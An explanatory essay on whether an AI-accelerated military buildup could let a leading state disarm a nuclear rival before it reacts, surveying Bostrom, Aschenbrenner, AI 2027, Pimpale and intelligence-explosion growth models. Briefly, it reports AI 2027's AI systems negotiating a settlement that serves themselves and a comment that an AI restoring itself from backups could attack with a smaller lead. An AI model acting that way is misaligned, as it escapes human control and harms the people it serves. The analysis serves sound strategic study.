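# Could an AI-driven military buildup outpace rival governments' ability to react?

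## What would it mean to outrun a government's decision loop?

An intelligence explosion is a large acceleration of AI progress because AI systems do AI research, so that years of advances take months or less. Some writers on AI strategy argue that the first state to have one could turn it into military power before other governments react. In this argument, the leader is the state ahead in AI, and the rival is a nuclear-armed state that fears the leader will disarm or dominate it. In the strongest version, the rival loses its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons before it responds to the danger.

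Military writers describe this kind of defeat as the winner getting inside the loser's decision loop. A government's decision loop is the cycle in which it notices a change, interprets it, decides what to do and carries out the decision. The phrase began with fighter pilots, and some of what it meant for them does not apply to states.

### From fighter pilots to governments

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel who flew in the Korean War and taught air tactics, divided a pilot's decisions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting (the "OODA loop"). Orienting means making sense of what the pilot observes, which depends on training, experience and culture. *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* (Boyd, 2018), a set of briefing slides that Air University Press published after his death, argues that a fighter should work at a faster tempo than its opponent or, better, get inside the opponent's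 loop. If one pilot changes the situation faster than the other can take it in, the slower pilot acts on an outdated picture of the fight and over-reacts or under-reacts.

Boyd advised combatants to "compress own time" and to "stretch-out adversary time", for instance by distorting what the adversary observes. A combatant can therefore gain the advantage in tempo by slowing the other side down, even if it gets no faster itself. In an AI-driven buildup, the leader can do this by hiding its progress, which delays its rival's reaction.

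Boyd meant the loop to apply well beyond air combat. His aims included a basis for grand strategy, and his examples included the German blitzkrieg of 1940 as well as duels between American F-86s and Soviet-built MiG-15s. But Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, doubted that the loop scales even beyond one-on-one air combat, where both pilots face similar circumstances and few inputs. In a large organisation, many people go through their own loops at different paces and depend on one another. Daniels also warned against treating speed as the measure of a good decision, because a side that rushes through its own loop may act at the wrong moment.

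Boyd's admirers concede part of this. The retired Marine officers Greenwood and Hoffman, in *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, kept his stress on relative tempo but replaced his four activities with discovery, design, decision, and dissemination and monitoring. They argued that groups make strategy by debating it, and that finding the right problem matters more than answering quickly. They dropped "act" because a high-level headquarters mostly gets other people to act and then checks whether the plan is working.

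For a whole government, the last part of the cycle, carrying out the decision, can take most of the time. A president may decide in an afternoon to buy a better defence against a new threat, but budgets, contracts, prototypes, tests, factories and training must follow. The *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) by GAO, the US Congress's auditors, put the average time for a major American weapon program to deliver a capability at more than 12 years. The Pentagon's "rapid" route is supposed to take five. *The Quick and the Dead*, a Hudson Institute report by Clark, Crone and Patt, found that classification reviews add weeks, moving money adds months, and formal approvals add years. It distinguishes quick decisions within a battle from the capacity to change a whole force between battles, and warns that AI without that capacity "simply thinks smarter or faster inside the same bottlenecks".

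A pilot who reacts a few seconds late may die, but a government can react a year late without irreversible loss if its opponent needs two years to build anything usable. A state can also have its response in place before the danger appears, which is roughly the purpose of keeping nuclear missile submarines on patrol. Outrunning a government is therefore more specific than confusing it, because the leader has to obtain a usable capability, and decide to use or threaten it, before the rival has an effective response in operation.

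### What the rival could lose

The main target in this race is the rival's second-strike capability, its ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. While both states have it, attacking first is suicidal, and each has to limit what it demands of the other. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explained this logic on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026. By Winter-Levy's figures, the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage over Russia on anything Russia cares about enough to risk escalation. If AI made the leading state enormously rich but left its rival's second-strike capability intact, much of that restraint would probably remain.

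Attacks on an opponent's military forces, here its nuclear weapons and the means of launching them, go by the name of counterforce. A successful counterforce first strike, as Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, observed, could start and finish a war between great powers within hours, because the defender would have nothing left to answer with. Lalwani described three routes by which a state could undermine a rival's second strike:

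1. It could find and destroy the weapons. Strategists call complete success a "splendid first strike". Missile silos stay where they are, so the hard part is locating submarines and truck-mounted launchers, which hide and move, and hitting all of them at nearly the same time. One submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be ruinous.
2. It could disable command, control and communications, the networks that warn leaders of an attack and carry their orders to the forces. In the United States these comprise more than 150 separate systems. Winter-Levy thought cyberattack the most plausible way in for AI, and noted that even a temporary disruption could buy time for the hunt for weapons.
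3. It could intercept the missiles that survive. A defence against land-based missiles has less than 30 minutes to detect the launch, track possibly hundreds of objects, tell warheads from decoys and hit them. Decoys usually cost less than interceptors.

An attacker could combine these, since a strike that destroyed most of an arsenal would leave fewer missiles for the defences to intercept. But states have prepared for some of this. British submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with instructions in case the government at home no longer exists, and the Soviet Union built a system, Perimeter, to trigger retaliation if an attack destroyed the leadership. In *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) added that American nuclear weapons are not networked, so nobody can hack them directly, though the systems that transmit launch orders might be vulnerable.

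Nuclear strategists disagree about how much of a rival's second-strike capability the leader would have to remove. Many academics think destroying 90 per cent of an arsenal achieves little, because the remaining tenth would still devastate the attacker. Another school of thought, known as damage limitation, has long had support in the US government. It holds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty, and that an opponent will take the leader's threats more seriously if it believes the leader could limit its own losses. On this view, the leader could have an advantage it could exploit well before a perfect first strike became possible. That would still fall short of a decisive advantage, which is a lead so large that rivals, including nuclear-armed ones, can no longer resist effectively.

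### The argument, step by step

Several writers have argued for some version of the following chain, which *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) summarises along with the doubts about it:

1. AI systems automate AI research. They take over enough of the work of designing, running and interpreting experiments that human researchers no longer set the pace.
2. AI progress accelerates, because each generation of systems helps to produce the next one sooner.
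3. The gains pass into military research. Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *The Free World Must Prevail*, from *Situational Awareness*, holds that superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, could quickly take a state through decades of military technology.
4. The leader fields the results: working equipment or software, in quantity, with people who know how to use it.
5. The rival has not yet responded effectively.
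6. The leader can exploit the gap, by attacking or, more cheaply, by threatening to.

The steps could fail for different reasons. Steps 1 and 2 are about laboratories, so evidence from laboratories can bear on them. Step 3 assumes that thinking is the bottleneck in weapons research, which may hold for code-breaking but much less for anything that needs years of sea trials. Step 4 also depends on factories and armed forces. Step 5 is about what another government has done by a particular date, which no measurement of AI progress can settle. Step 6 says "can", but leaders would still have to decide to act. The United States had nuclear weapons for some years before the Soviet Union did, and its leaders chose not to launch a preventive nuclear attack.

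According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), some versions also rely on the assumption that production will grow explosively once AI automates key industries, with robot factories making thousands of interceptors for each opposing missile. Such growth would shorten step 4 but would also be hard to hide, which may make step 5 less likely to hold.

### Two speeds and an inequality

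Winter-Levy reduced the problem to how fast, in calendar months or years, AI progress proceeds and turns into advantage compared with how fast the threatened states adapt. If advantage arrives faster than adaptation, a window of vulnerability opens between the time the leader's capability becomes usable and the time the rival's response becomes effective. Very rapid AI progress could open such a window, but so could ordinary progress if bureaucracy or politics slows the rival government.

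Written out by stages, the leader outruns the rival if:

**research + building and testing + the leader's decision < noticing + the rival's decision + an effective response**

The left side is the leader's timeline and the right side is the rival's reaction time. The comparison only makes sense if both are measured from the same moment, such as when AI research begins to accelerate sharply. The rival's time to notice therefore includes any months in which it could not have seen anything.

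*Research* lasts until the leader has a design or method that should work. *Building and testing* covers the production, installation, training and trials needed to turn it into a capability that commanders could use with some confidence. That confidence is especially hard to gain for a splendid first strike, because nobody can rehearse one against the real targets. *The leader's decision* is the time its government takes to decide to use the capability or threaten to use it.

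*Noticing* a rival's buildup includes believing the evidence for it. According to an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute, aircraft fitted with paper filters picked up radioactive debris from the first Soviet atomic test, but some senior American officials still would not accept that the US nuclear monopoly was over. The essay predicts that there will be no comparable way to detect superintelligence. How easily rivals notice a buildup also depends heavily on what the leader is building. Winter-Levy pointed out that better analysis of intelligence the United States already collects might be nearly invisible to its adversaries, while filling the ocean with sensors would be plain to see.

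*The rival's decision* runs from belief to an order, and *an effective response* runs from the order until the response works. A response works if it restores enough doubt that the leader would not dare to strike, which is easier than catching up in AI. Some of the means are crude, such as netting over roads, decoy launchers and faster trucks. Goldstein and Salib mentioned more dangerous measures, such as giving more people the authority to launch, or machinery that fires the arsenal automatically. Redesigning major forces takes far longer. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) gives the example of America's new class of missile submarine, whose first boat was started in 2020 and is due to be finished in 2031.

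Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader needs six months for research and 12 for building and testing, while the rival needs 24 months from the same start to get an effective response working. The leader then has a six-month window. It can use that window if it takes three months to decide, but not if it takes eight, even though its technology was ready first.

Adding up the length of each stage overstates the total time when stages overlap. The leader can order factories before the research is finished, at the risk of building the wrong thing, and its officials can debate what to do while tests continue. The rival can start making decoys before it has confirmed its suspicions. Only the time a stage adds to the total should count. If the rival's existing precautions defeat the new capability, no window opens.

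The two sides of the inequality also affect each other. A rival's new decoy can send the leader back to research and testing, and the leader's answer to the decoy can force the rival to respond again. Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect such moves and countermoves in every part of the nuclear contest. A window can therefore close and reopen, and neither government may be sure at the time whether it is open.

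### Three claims that need separate evidence

Any one of three claims can be true without the others: that AI progress will be fast, that military capability will grow fast, and that rivals will react slowly. Discussions of the subject often conflate them.

Military capability could lag behind even very fast AI progress if weapons still had to pass through decade-long programs. Another Modern War Institute essay, from 2026, says the assumption that breakthroughs in American laboratories become lasting and exclusive military advantage needs scrutiny. Military capability can also change quickly on both sides at once. Clark and colleagues describe electronic warfare, flight profiles and drone payloads in Ukraine changing over weeks, with performance gains often disappearing before they matter. When both sides change this quickly, only the faster one gains an advantage from its speed.

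Rivals can also be slow to react when technology is changing at a normal pace. Winter-Levy cited research by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green on the Cold War, when the Soviet navy was somewhat slow to make its submarines quieter and to change how it used them. For part of the period from the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines better than most people realised. This window of vulnerability opened without an intelligence explosion, but it never came close to allowing a splendid first strike, so Soviet slowness alone did not give the United States a decisive advantage.

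## Who makes the argument, and what does each version claim?

Writers who expect AI to create a far wider window of vulnerability than the Cold War one disagree about the cause. Some think the leader could finish its buildup within months. Others think the buildup could take ten years or more, but expect the rival to fall behind anyway because countermeasures cost too much or because it has no advanced AI of its own.

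### How much time a takeoff leaves

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, set the terms of the debate in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He asked how long it would take to get from an AI system about as capable as an adult human to one vastly more capable than all of humanity put together. He called this transition the takeoff, and he distinguished three speeds by what people could still do while it was happening:

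- In a slow takeoff, lasting decades or centuries, governments could try one policy after another, train experts, negotiate treaties and build the means to enforce them.
- In a moderate takeoff, lasting months or years, they would have some chance to respond but no time to build new political or security systems. They would have to make do with the ones they had.
- In a fast takeoff, lasting minutes, hours or days, word would hardly get out before it was over, and everything would depend on earlier preparations. At most, someone might carry out a simple planned action, which Bostrom compared to opening the nuclear suitcase.

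The project behind a moderate takeoff might also keep it secret. Bostrom added, though, that intelligence agencies would probably be watching the most promising projects if they already took an intelligence explosion seriously. He thought a slow takeoff less likely than the other two, and he gave his reasons in terms of a ratio:

**rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance**

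Optimisation power is how much skilled design effort goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, outside researchers supply most of the effort. After a point Bostrom called the crossover, the system supplies most of it, so each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one.

One of Bostrom's examples starts with researchers whose steady effort doubles the system's capability every 18 months. At the crossover, the system contributes as much as they do, which doubles the total effort. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and capability grows a thousandfold within about 18 months of the crossover. Bostrom offered this only as an illustration, and it depends on improvement getting easier as the system gets better. If the difficulty stays constant, a system that supplies all its own effort keeps doubling its capability at fixed intervals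 rather than at ever shorter ones.

Bostrom also showed how a short lead could become decisive in a moderate takeoff. Suppose a project takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence. With a six-month head start, it would reach superintelligence three months before its competitor reached the crossover. Leads of that size are common. For six technologies over which the Cold War superpowers competed, Bostrom estimated that the gap between first and second ranged from about one month for human spaceflight to about five years for missiles with several independently aimed warheads.

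*Superintelligence 6*, a guide for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes getting a project to the crossover as the most doubtful step. If Google made its search engine 10 per cent faster, its own staff might save 0.05 per cent of their working time, which would barely speed up the next improvement. The feedback becomes strong only when a system does most of the work of improving itself, and Bostrom did not estimate how far away that was.

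Bostrom describes a competition between research projects, which may or may not belong to a government. The winner secures its position by disabling the other projects. Ten years later, other writers turned this into an argument about armed states.

### From years of lead to "mere months"

In Situational Awareness (June 2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast the contest as one between the United States and China. He imagined billions of automated scientists and engineers making a century of military progress in less than ten years. He used the 1991 Gulf War to illustrate how much such a lead would matter.

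Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition barely matched it in troops, tanks and artillery, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The ground war lasted 100 hours. Aschenbrenner counts 292 coalition dead and 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqi dead, and the coalition lost 31 tanks to Iraq's more than 3,000. The coalition's advantage came from fairly ordinary technology: guided munitions, early stealth aircraft, better sensors, and sights that let tank crews see through darkness and dust.

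Aschenbrenner argues that a modest lead in AI could become an overwhelming lead in weapons. If AI compresses a century of technological progress into a decade, each year brings at least ten years of progress at the old rate, and a lead of two or three years equals the gap between the coalition and Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. That war supports his claim that a technological lead can be decisive once an army has it in the field. But the coalition fought with weapons it had already built and crews it had already trained, so the war doesn't show how quickly a state could field several decades' worth of new technology. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons.

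His argument therefore needs further claims to cover a nuclear-armed rival. He expects better sensors to find even the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers, huge numbers of mouse-sized drones to slip behind enemy lines and sabotage nuclear forces, and much better defences to stop the remaining missiles. He considers this likely enough to write that a lead of a couple of years would mean "complete dominance". He concedes that nobody knows the limits of science or how much friction would slow things down.

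His better-known claim is that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, because a few months could then separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. He wrote that the first superintelligences would perhaps be enough to give a decisive advantage even before anyone deployed them widely. The weapons he had in mind for this case need relatively little manufacturing: hacking that shuts down an opponent's forces, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders and their families, and engineered pathogens.

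Aschenbrenner thought China's government would notice the growth in AI revenue and computing clusters, and that it might build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. Unless American laboratories improved their security, China could also steal the key algorithms, or a finished automated researcher, and start its own intelligence explosion. If it took fewer precautions, it might finish first. China could therefore hold the lead of months in his argument as easily as the United States could.

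### Two conditions and two sizes of advantage

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepted the premises of the race for the sake of argument and identified two further conditions that would have to hold for superintelligence to give its first developer a decisive military advantage.

The first condition is an extremely rapid or discontinuous leap in military capability. If capability grew gradually, other states could keep up by running their own projects. They would also have time to see where the leader's project was heading and stop it by coercion or force. The second condition is that the leap undermines existing deterrents, above all rivals' credible threat of nuclear retaliation. A large improvement in tanks, drones or logistics would not meet this condition.

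The first condition is about whether the leader can finish before the rival reacts, and the second is about what the leader has when it finishes. Katzke and Futerman assumed both without arguing for either. They wanted to show that advocates of racing to superintelligence contradict themselves. A state has reason to race only if it understands what superintelligence would do to the balance of power, and a rival that understands the same thing has reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The rival might not attack if it did not grasp what was happening, if the leader kept its project secret, or if the rival believed it could still win. The first possibility contradicts the advocates' own assumption that states are well informed, and Katzke and Futerman thought the second was probably impossible for a project of the necessary size.

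A rival might still understand the danger in general but miss the moment when it becomes acute, and the argument about decision loops requires only that. But the objection does rule out one simple version of the argument, in which the leader's government sees exactly what is coming and other governments see nothing.

The second condition also has degrees. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper describes superintelligence as a way to speed up all later military innovation, and distinguishes two results. "Subnuclear dominance" would let a state overpower others without disturbing nuclear deterrence, for instance with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, or with a new generation of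 drones. A "strategic monopoly" would upset the nuclear balance itself. The paper's possible routes to this include a "transparent ocean" in which submarines cannot hide, a way of locating every mobile launcher, and a defence that stops ballistic missiles.

This distinction weakens the claim about months. Most of what Aschenbrenner thought the first superintelligences could do before wide deployment looks like subnuclear dominance. Making submarines detectable across an ocean or building a missile shield takes a lot of equipment as well as good ideas. Hacking would be an exception if it could reach the systems that carry launch orders.

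Hendrycks and his co-authors compared a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the Conquistadors facing the Aztecs. They used the comparison to show how lopsided the contest might be, but didn't say how long it would take to become so. Deterrence, one of the three parts of their strategy, rests on the expectation that rivals would sabotage any project that seemed about to produce such an advantage.

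### A timetable, month by month

In April 2025, forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, published a forecast with dates for the acceleration. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a story about two fictional companies, the American OpenBrain and the Chinese DeepCent. It uses a research multiplier to track the pace. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a week of research with AI help yields as much algorithmic progress as a week and a half without it. Algorithmic progress means finding methods that get more performance from the same computing power, and it accounts for about half of overall AI progress.

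| Date in the story | Leading American system | Multiplier | The Chinese project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to mid-2026 | Agent-1, a fast coder that needs close management | 1.5 | About six months behind; the state starts to pool its companies' research |
| January to February 2027 | Agent-2, almost as good as the top human research engineers | 3 | Steals Agent-2 |
| March 2027 | Agent-3, a superhuman coder | 4 | Adapts the stolen Agent-2 to its own chips |
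| August 2027 | Agent-3, after further training | 25 | Two months behind, with a multiplier of 10 |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, better at AI research than any human | About 50 | Still about two months behind |

The multipliers are small relative to the labour behind them. In March, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of Agent-3, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed, but algorithmic progress is only four times as fast. Coding is no longer the bottleneck by then, but progress still depends on judging which experiments are worth running and having the computing power to run them. In September, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of Agent-4 thinking about 50 times as fast as people, but the shortage of computing power for experiments still limits it to about a year of algorithmic progress per week.

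In the story, OpenBrain has Agent-5 in November 2027. The gap in ability between Agent-5 and the best human researchers is twice the gap between a genius and an ordinary OpenBrain scientist. DeepCent is three months behind, and China offers large concessions in return for a pause. By mid-2028 Agent-5 far exceeds the best humans in every field. The progress from automated coding to Agent-5 takes eight months, and the progress from automated coding to general superintelligence takes a little over a year.

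*AI 2027* supports the argument about outrunning governments less than this pace suggests. Chinese spies have been inside OpenBrain for years, and China knows about Agent-2 when only a few dozen American officials do. In August, when the White House finally grasps what is happening, defence officials ask whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless, but they never find out. In the version where the race continues, both countries begin a military buildup in 2028 and are "bristling with new weapons" by 2029. Neither disarms the other, and their AI systems negotiate a settlement that turns out to serve the AI systems. Although the leader's research moves extraordinarily fast, its lead never gives it time to act before its rival can respond, largely because the rival has capable AI of its own and is two or three months behind.

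Kokotajlo and his co-authors described much of this as guesswork. The web version of *AI 2027* warns that the progress it describes for 2027 could plausibly go up to five times slower or faster, so one year's progress could take five years or about ten weeks. A rival could change its forces in some ways in five years, but in ten weeks it could do little more than give orders to the forces it already has. A later note adds that 2027 was the group's single most likely year for human-level general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later.

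### Slower progress, slower institutions

The argument can also work without an explosion that takes only months. In *AI and International Security* (February 2026), for example, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues at OpenAI asked readers to suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing, the technology for finding submarines, advance ten times as fast as before.

If science advanced at ten times its old pace from 2030, navies in 2040 would have the sensing technology they would otherwise have expected in about 2130. The last of the twelve planned Columbia-class submarines, the boats that will carry much of the American nuclear deterrent, will not yet have made its first deployment by then. Pruet and his co-authors estimate that the science of 2040 would already be fifty years past the level expected at the end of that boat's service life, which implies that it would retire around 2080. Science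 would reach the level expected for 2080 in 2035, years before the boat's first deployment.

The example is an illustration, not a forecast, and its tenfold figure is an assumption. Pruet and colleagues avoided predictions about timelines, and none of the national security leaders and other experts they interviewed was confident they could predict how AI would change the field. The example also assumes that more research can always improve sensing, but the physics of sound and light in seawater may set limits that research cannot overcome. A country that knew how to build a better sensor would also still need to produce and deploy enough of them.

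Even so, the example shows that a threatened state could lose a race that lasts ten years. Everyone could watch the sensing technology improve, but a navy plans its submarines decades ahead. Pruet and colleagues wrote that the United States has no structures, culture or experience to prepare it for a century of military science every decade. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes a similar point about governments in general, which would have to settle hard questions far faster than their institutions were designed to. This problem affects the leader as well as its rivals. In the submarine example, the United States, the country most often cast as the leader, has the deterrent that goes out of date.

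### Pricing the rival out

Govind Pimpale of the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, published another slow version of the argument in June 2026, in which falling costs drive the buildup. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI-assisted research and development could make military hardware ten times cheaper to develop and produce. Much of the price of a satellite or an interceptor comes from engineering, testing, paperwork and administration, and AI could do most of that work even without advances in robotics.

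Besides destroying the submarines, mobile launchers and silos and stopping any missiles that survive, his attacker must overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons. It must also defeat launch on warning, the policy of launching after sensors report an attack but before its warheads land.

Pimpale argues that cost, not physics, prevented any of this from being done on the necessary scale. He expects three parts of the task to become much easier. Cheap radar and laser satellites could expose submarines, and underwater drones could keep following them. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit could stop surviving missiles. More accurate missiles could carry much smaller warheads, which might reduce the expected deaths in a counterforce strike from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

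The rival can respond by building more silos, submarines and launchers, which works for a while. But the two sides are then in a spending contest, in which the key number is how much one side must spend to offset each dollar the other spends. At present the rival has the advantage, since a missile usually costs less than the means of stopping it. Cheap AI labour would lower the leader's costs but not the rival's. Pimpale illustrates this with an interceptor whose cost falls a hundredfold, from $10 million to $100,000, while the missile's stays at $1 million. However, he forecasts only a tenfold fall, which in this example would bring the interceptor down to $1 million and remove the rival's cost advantage without giving the leader one.

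In a longer companion essay, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale defines a decisive strategic advantage as the ability to disable all other states' nuclear arsenals at the same time without suffering unacceptable damage. By this definition, the United States would not have a decisive strategic advantage if it could disarm China but not Russia.

Pimpale's version challenges the first condition in *The Manhattan Trap*. Katzke and Futerman thought that gradual progress would let rivals keep up or interfere. Pimpale answers that keeping up may cost more than the rival can afford, and that interference works only early, before the leading country has trained the AI systems that give it its advantage. But the rival in his account has most of a decade to notice the buildup. He says the United States is already working on radar satellites and on Golden Dome, its planned missile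 defence system, and he expects worried governments to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launch on warning before any of the large projects is complete. Surprise therefore plays little part. If the rival loses, it will be because it could not pay for a response, or because it saw the danger and acted too late.

### What a nuclear deterrent buys

The online essay *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because new weapons arrived slowly enough for the other side to adapt. It gives the example of the mid-1950s, when the Soviet Union still relied on bombers and had no nuclear submarine. If the United States had acquired a modern intercontinental missile then, it would have been tempted to strike first, and the Soviets would have been tempted to attack before the missile was ready. The essay argues that AI could take away the time to adapt by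 moving the leader years, decades or even centuries ahead.

The author is nevertheless sceptical of the usual methods of disarming a rival. An attacker that knew only roughly where a submarine was might have to fire many warheads across stretches of ocean to be sure of sinking it. An attack on command systems would more realistically suppress the rival's decision-making for minutes or hours than permanently. A defence based on orbiting interceptors would need more than 1,600 of them to reliably destroy a single North Korean Hwasong-18 missile, because most would be over the wrong part of the Earth at any moment. The author finds a combination of first strike and missile defence more plausible.

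It also describes a method that involves no strike. The leader could make a series of demands, each too small to be worth a nuclear war, and back them with conventional superiority, deniable attacks on industry and AI-generated persuasion. The danger is that nobody knows in advance which demand would provoke a war.

The essay's verdict depends on who the rival is:

- China would probably keep its deterrent, even if the United States got to human-level AI first. It has fewer warheads than Russia, but it has its own AI industry, which could automate its factories, help its leaders resist manipulation and design new weapons. As long as the United States doubted that a strike would succeed, China would gain time, and it could use the time to create more doubt.
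- Russia has a huge and varied arsenal and almost no capacity to compete in AI. Unless China or someone else supplied it with chips and models, its economy and its forces would become obsolete, and it might collapse politically without a war.
- The smaller nuclear powers are the most exposed. They have fewer warheads and fewer ways to deliver them, and most depend more on others, as North Korea does on Chinese food and coal. A disarming strike would be easier, and so would economic pressure.

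The essay's reasoning about China is its strongest part because it identifies how the cycle could fail. Each round of doubt has to last long enough for China to finish its next improvement. A leading country that moved faster would break the cycle, but according to the essay, the United States is unlikely to build weapons and defences quickly enough to do that.

The essay's verdict on Russia is weaker. The essay predicts that Russia will lose wealth and influence, which is different from losing the ability to retaliate. It cites the Soviet Union as a state that fell without a military defeat, but the Soviet collapse left Russia with a very large nuclear arsenal that other states still have to take into account. Russia would lose its second-strike capability only if somebody built systems that could find and stop its weapons, or if Russia became too poor to maintain them.

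In the discussion below the essay, its author added that the necessary lead also depends on the attacker. A government that cares about its cities would need to be almost certain of escaping retaliation. A government that cared less, or an AI system that could restore itself from backups, could act with a smaller lead.

### What each version needs from the rival

Only some of these versions, including Aschenbrenner's stronger claim and Bostrom's example of the six-month head start, need the leader to finish in months. In *AI 2027*, research moves fast enough for this, but the military buildup takes longer and the rival keeps pace. All three rely on an acceleration so steep that a short delay at the start becomes a large gap in capability. They can therefore apply to a rival with good AI of its own, provided it does not steal the leader's systems or begin its own acceleration soon enough.

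The submarine example from OpenAI depends on a rival adapting more slowly than the technology advances. Aschenbrenner's weaker claim, about a lead of a few years, is similar. Neither requires surprise, and either could come true at a much slower pace than the one in *AI 2027*. But both assume that the rival cannot use the same advances to protect itself. If China's research into quieter submarines also went ten times faster, better American sensors might give the United States no advantage.

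The assumption that the rival lacks comparable AI is explicit in Pimpale's version and in the essay's verdicts on Russia and the smaller powers. Hendrycks and colleagues also make it when they write of a state with "sole possession" of superintelligence. Under this assumption, the leader can take years, because the rival cannot use the time to build a better defence. The assumption also limits where the argument applies. Russia might fit it, though its arsenal is among the hardest in the world to destroy. China does not fit it at present, so a claim that the United States could disarm China depends much more on the leader's speed, and first of all on how far AI can accelerate AI research.

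## How fast could AI research speed itself up?

The claim that a leader could finish its buildup within months depends on a feedback loop in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates how strong this loop could become. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are trying to automate their own research.

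### How the loop works

An AI system that can write code and run experiments adds to a company's research workforce, because the company can run many copies of it. The larger workforce finds better algorithms, training methods and training data. The company uses these to build a system that is more capable, needs less computing power to run, or both, and then uses that system in the next round of research. A more capable system does more of the research unaided, and one that needs less computing power lets the company run more copies on the same chips.

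A company can improve its AI software using chips it already has, and put the better software to work on research almost immediately. Better chips take years of manufacturing and construction, so arguments that AI research could speed itself up quickly focus on software.

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run about 20 million automated researchers, with a plausible range of 2 million to 200 million. The leading companies employ thousands of people in research. OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write), and on one set of research tasks, AI systems used about 500,000 tokens to do what would be a day's work for a person. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers will cost no more to run than today's systems.

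Twenty million researchers would duplicate one another's work, compete for the same chips and use up the easy ideas, so they would not make progress thousands of times faster. Whether the loop speeds up or dies out depends on how these losses compare with the gains from a growing workforce.

### When progress accelerates and when it fades

Let A stand for the quality of the software, measured for instance by how many automated researchers a company can run on a fixed stock of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling A doubles the workforce. Two numbers then determine what happens next:

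- λ (lambda) measures how much a larger workforce helps. Doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2^λ.
- β (beta) measures how much harder it gets to find improvements. Each time A doubles, the next one per cent of improvement takes 2^β times as much work as before.

Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate of A by 2^λ ÷ 2^β, which is 2^(λ − β). In general, with c as a constant:

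**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)**

If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises as the software improves, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. If they are equal, every doubling takes the same time. If λ is smaller, each doubling takes longer and progress fades. The returns to research effort, r, express the comparison as a ratio:

**r = λ ÷ β**

Progress accelerates when r is above 1, holds its pace when r is exactly 1, and fades when r is below 1.

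### Tenfold in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues took their values from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated r from historical data on three subfields of AI research. Their central estimates ranged from 1.2 to 1.9. Across the subfields, λ averages 1.40 and β averages 1.01, which makes r about 1.39. At these values, doubling the workforce multiplies its output by 2.6, but each further improvement takes twice as much work as before. The growth rate therefore rises by a factor of 1.31, and each doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the last.

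Chan and colleagues used today's pace for the first doubling, with better software doubling training efficiency in about 4.5 months. The next doubling takes 3.4 months, the one after that 2.6, and so on. After nine doublings, about 17 months have passed and progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

Most of the acceleration comes late. The first 17 months bring a little over three years' worth of progress at today's pace. If the formula still held after that, A would become infinite about two months later, so something must slow the process down before then.

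The result is very sensitive to r. The table below uses the same method, with β at 1.01 and a first doubling of 4.5 months:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time until progress is ten times as fast | Improvement in software by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 115% | Never | – |
| 1.0 | 100% | Never | – |
| 1.1 | 93% | About 5 years | About 8 billion-fold |
| 1.2 | 87% | About 2.6 years | About 90,000-fold |
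| 1.39 | 76% | About 17 months | About 370-fold |
| 1.9 | 53% | About 9 months | About 13-fold |

If r is only slightly above 1, the software might reach its physical or mathematical limits long before progress becomes ten times as fast. A 370-fold improvement is easier to imagine. According to Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 language model, by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

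An average λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it implies that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate effort and have to coordinate. If λ is 1 and r stays at 1.39, progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months instead of 17. If λ is 1 and β stays at 1.01, r falls just below 1 and progress never accelerates.

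### Do ideas run out too quickly?

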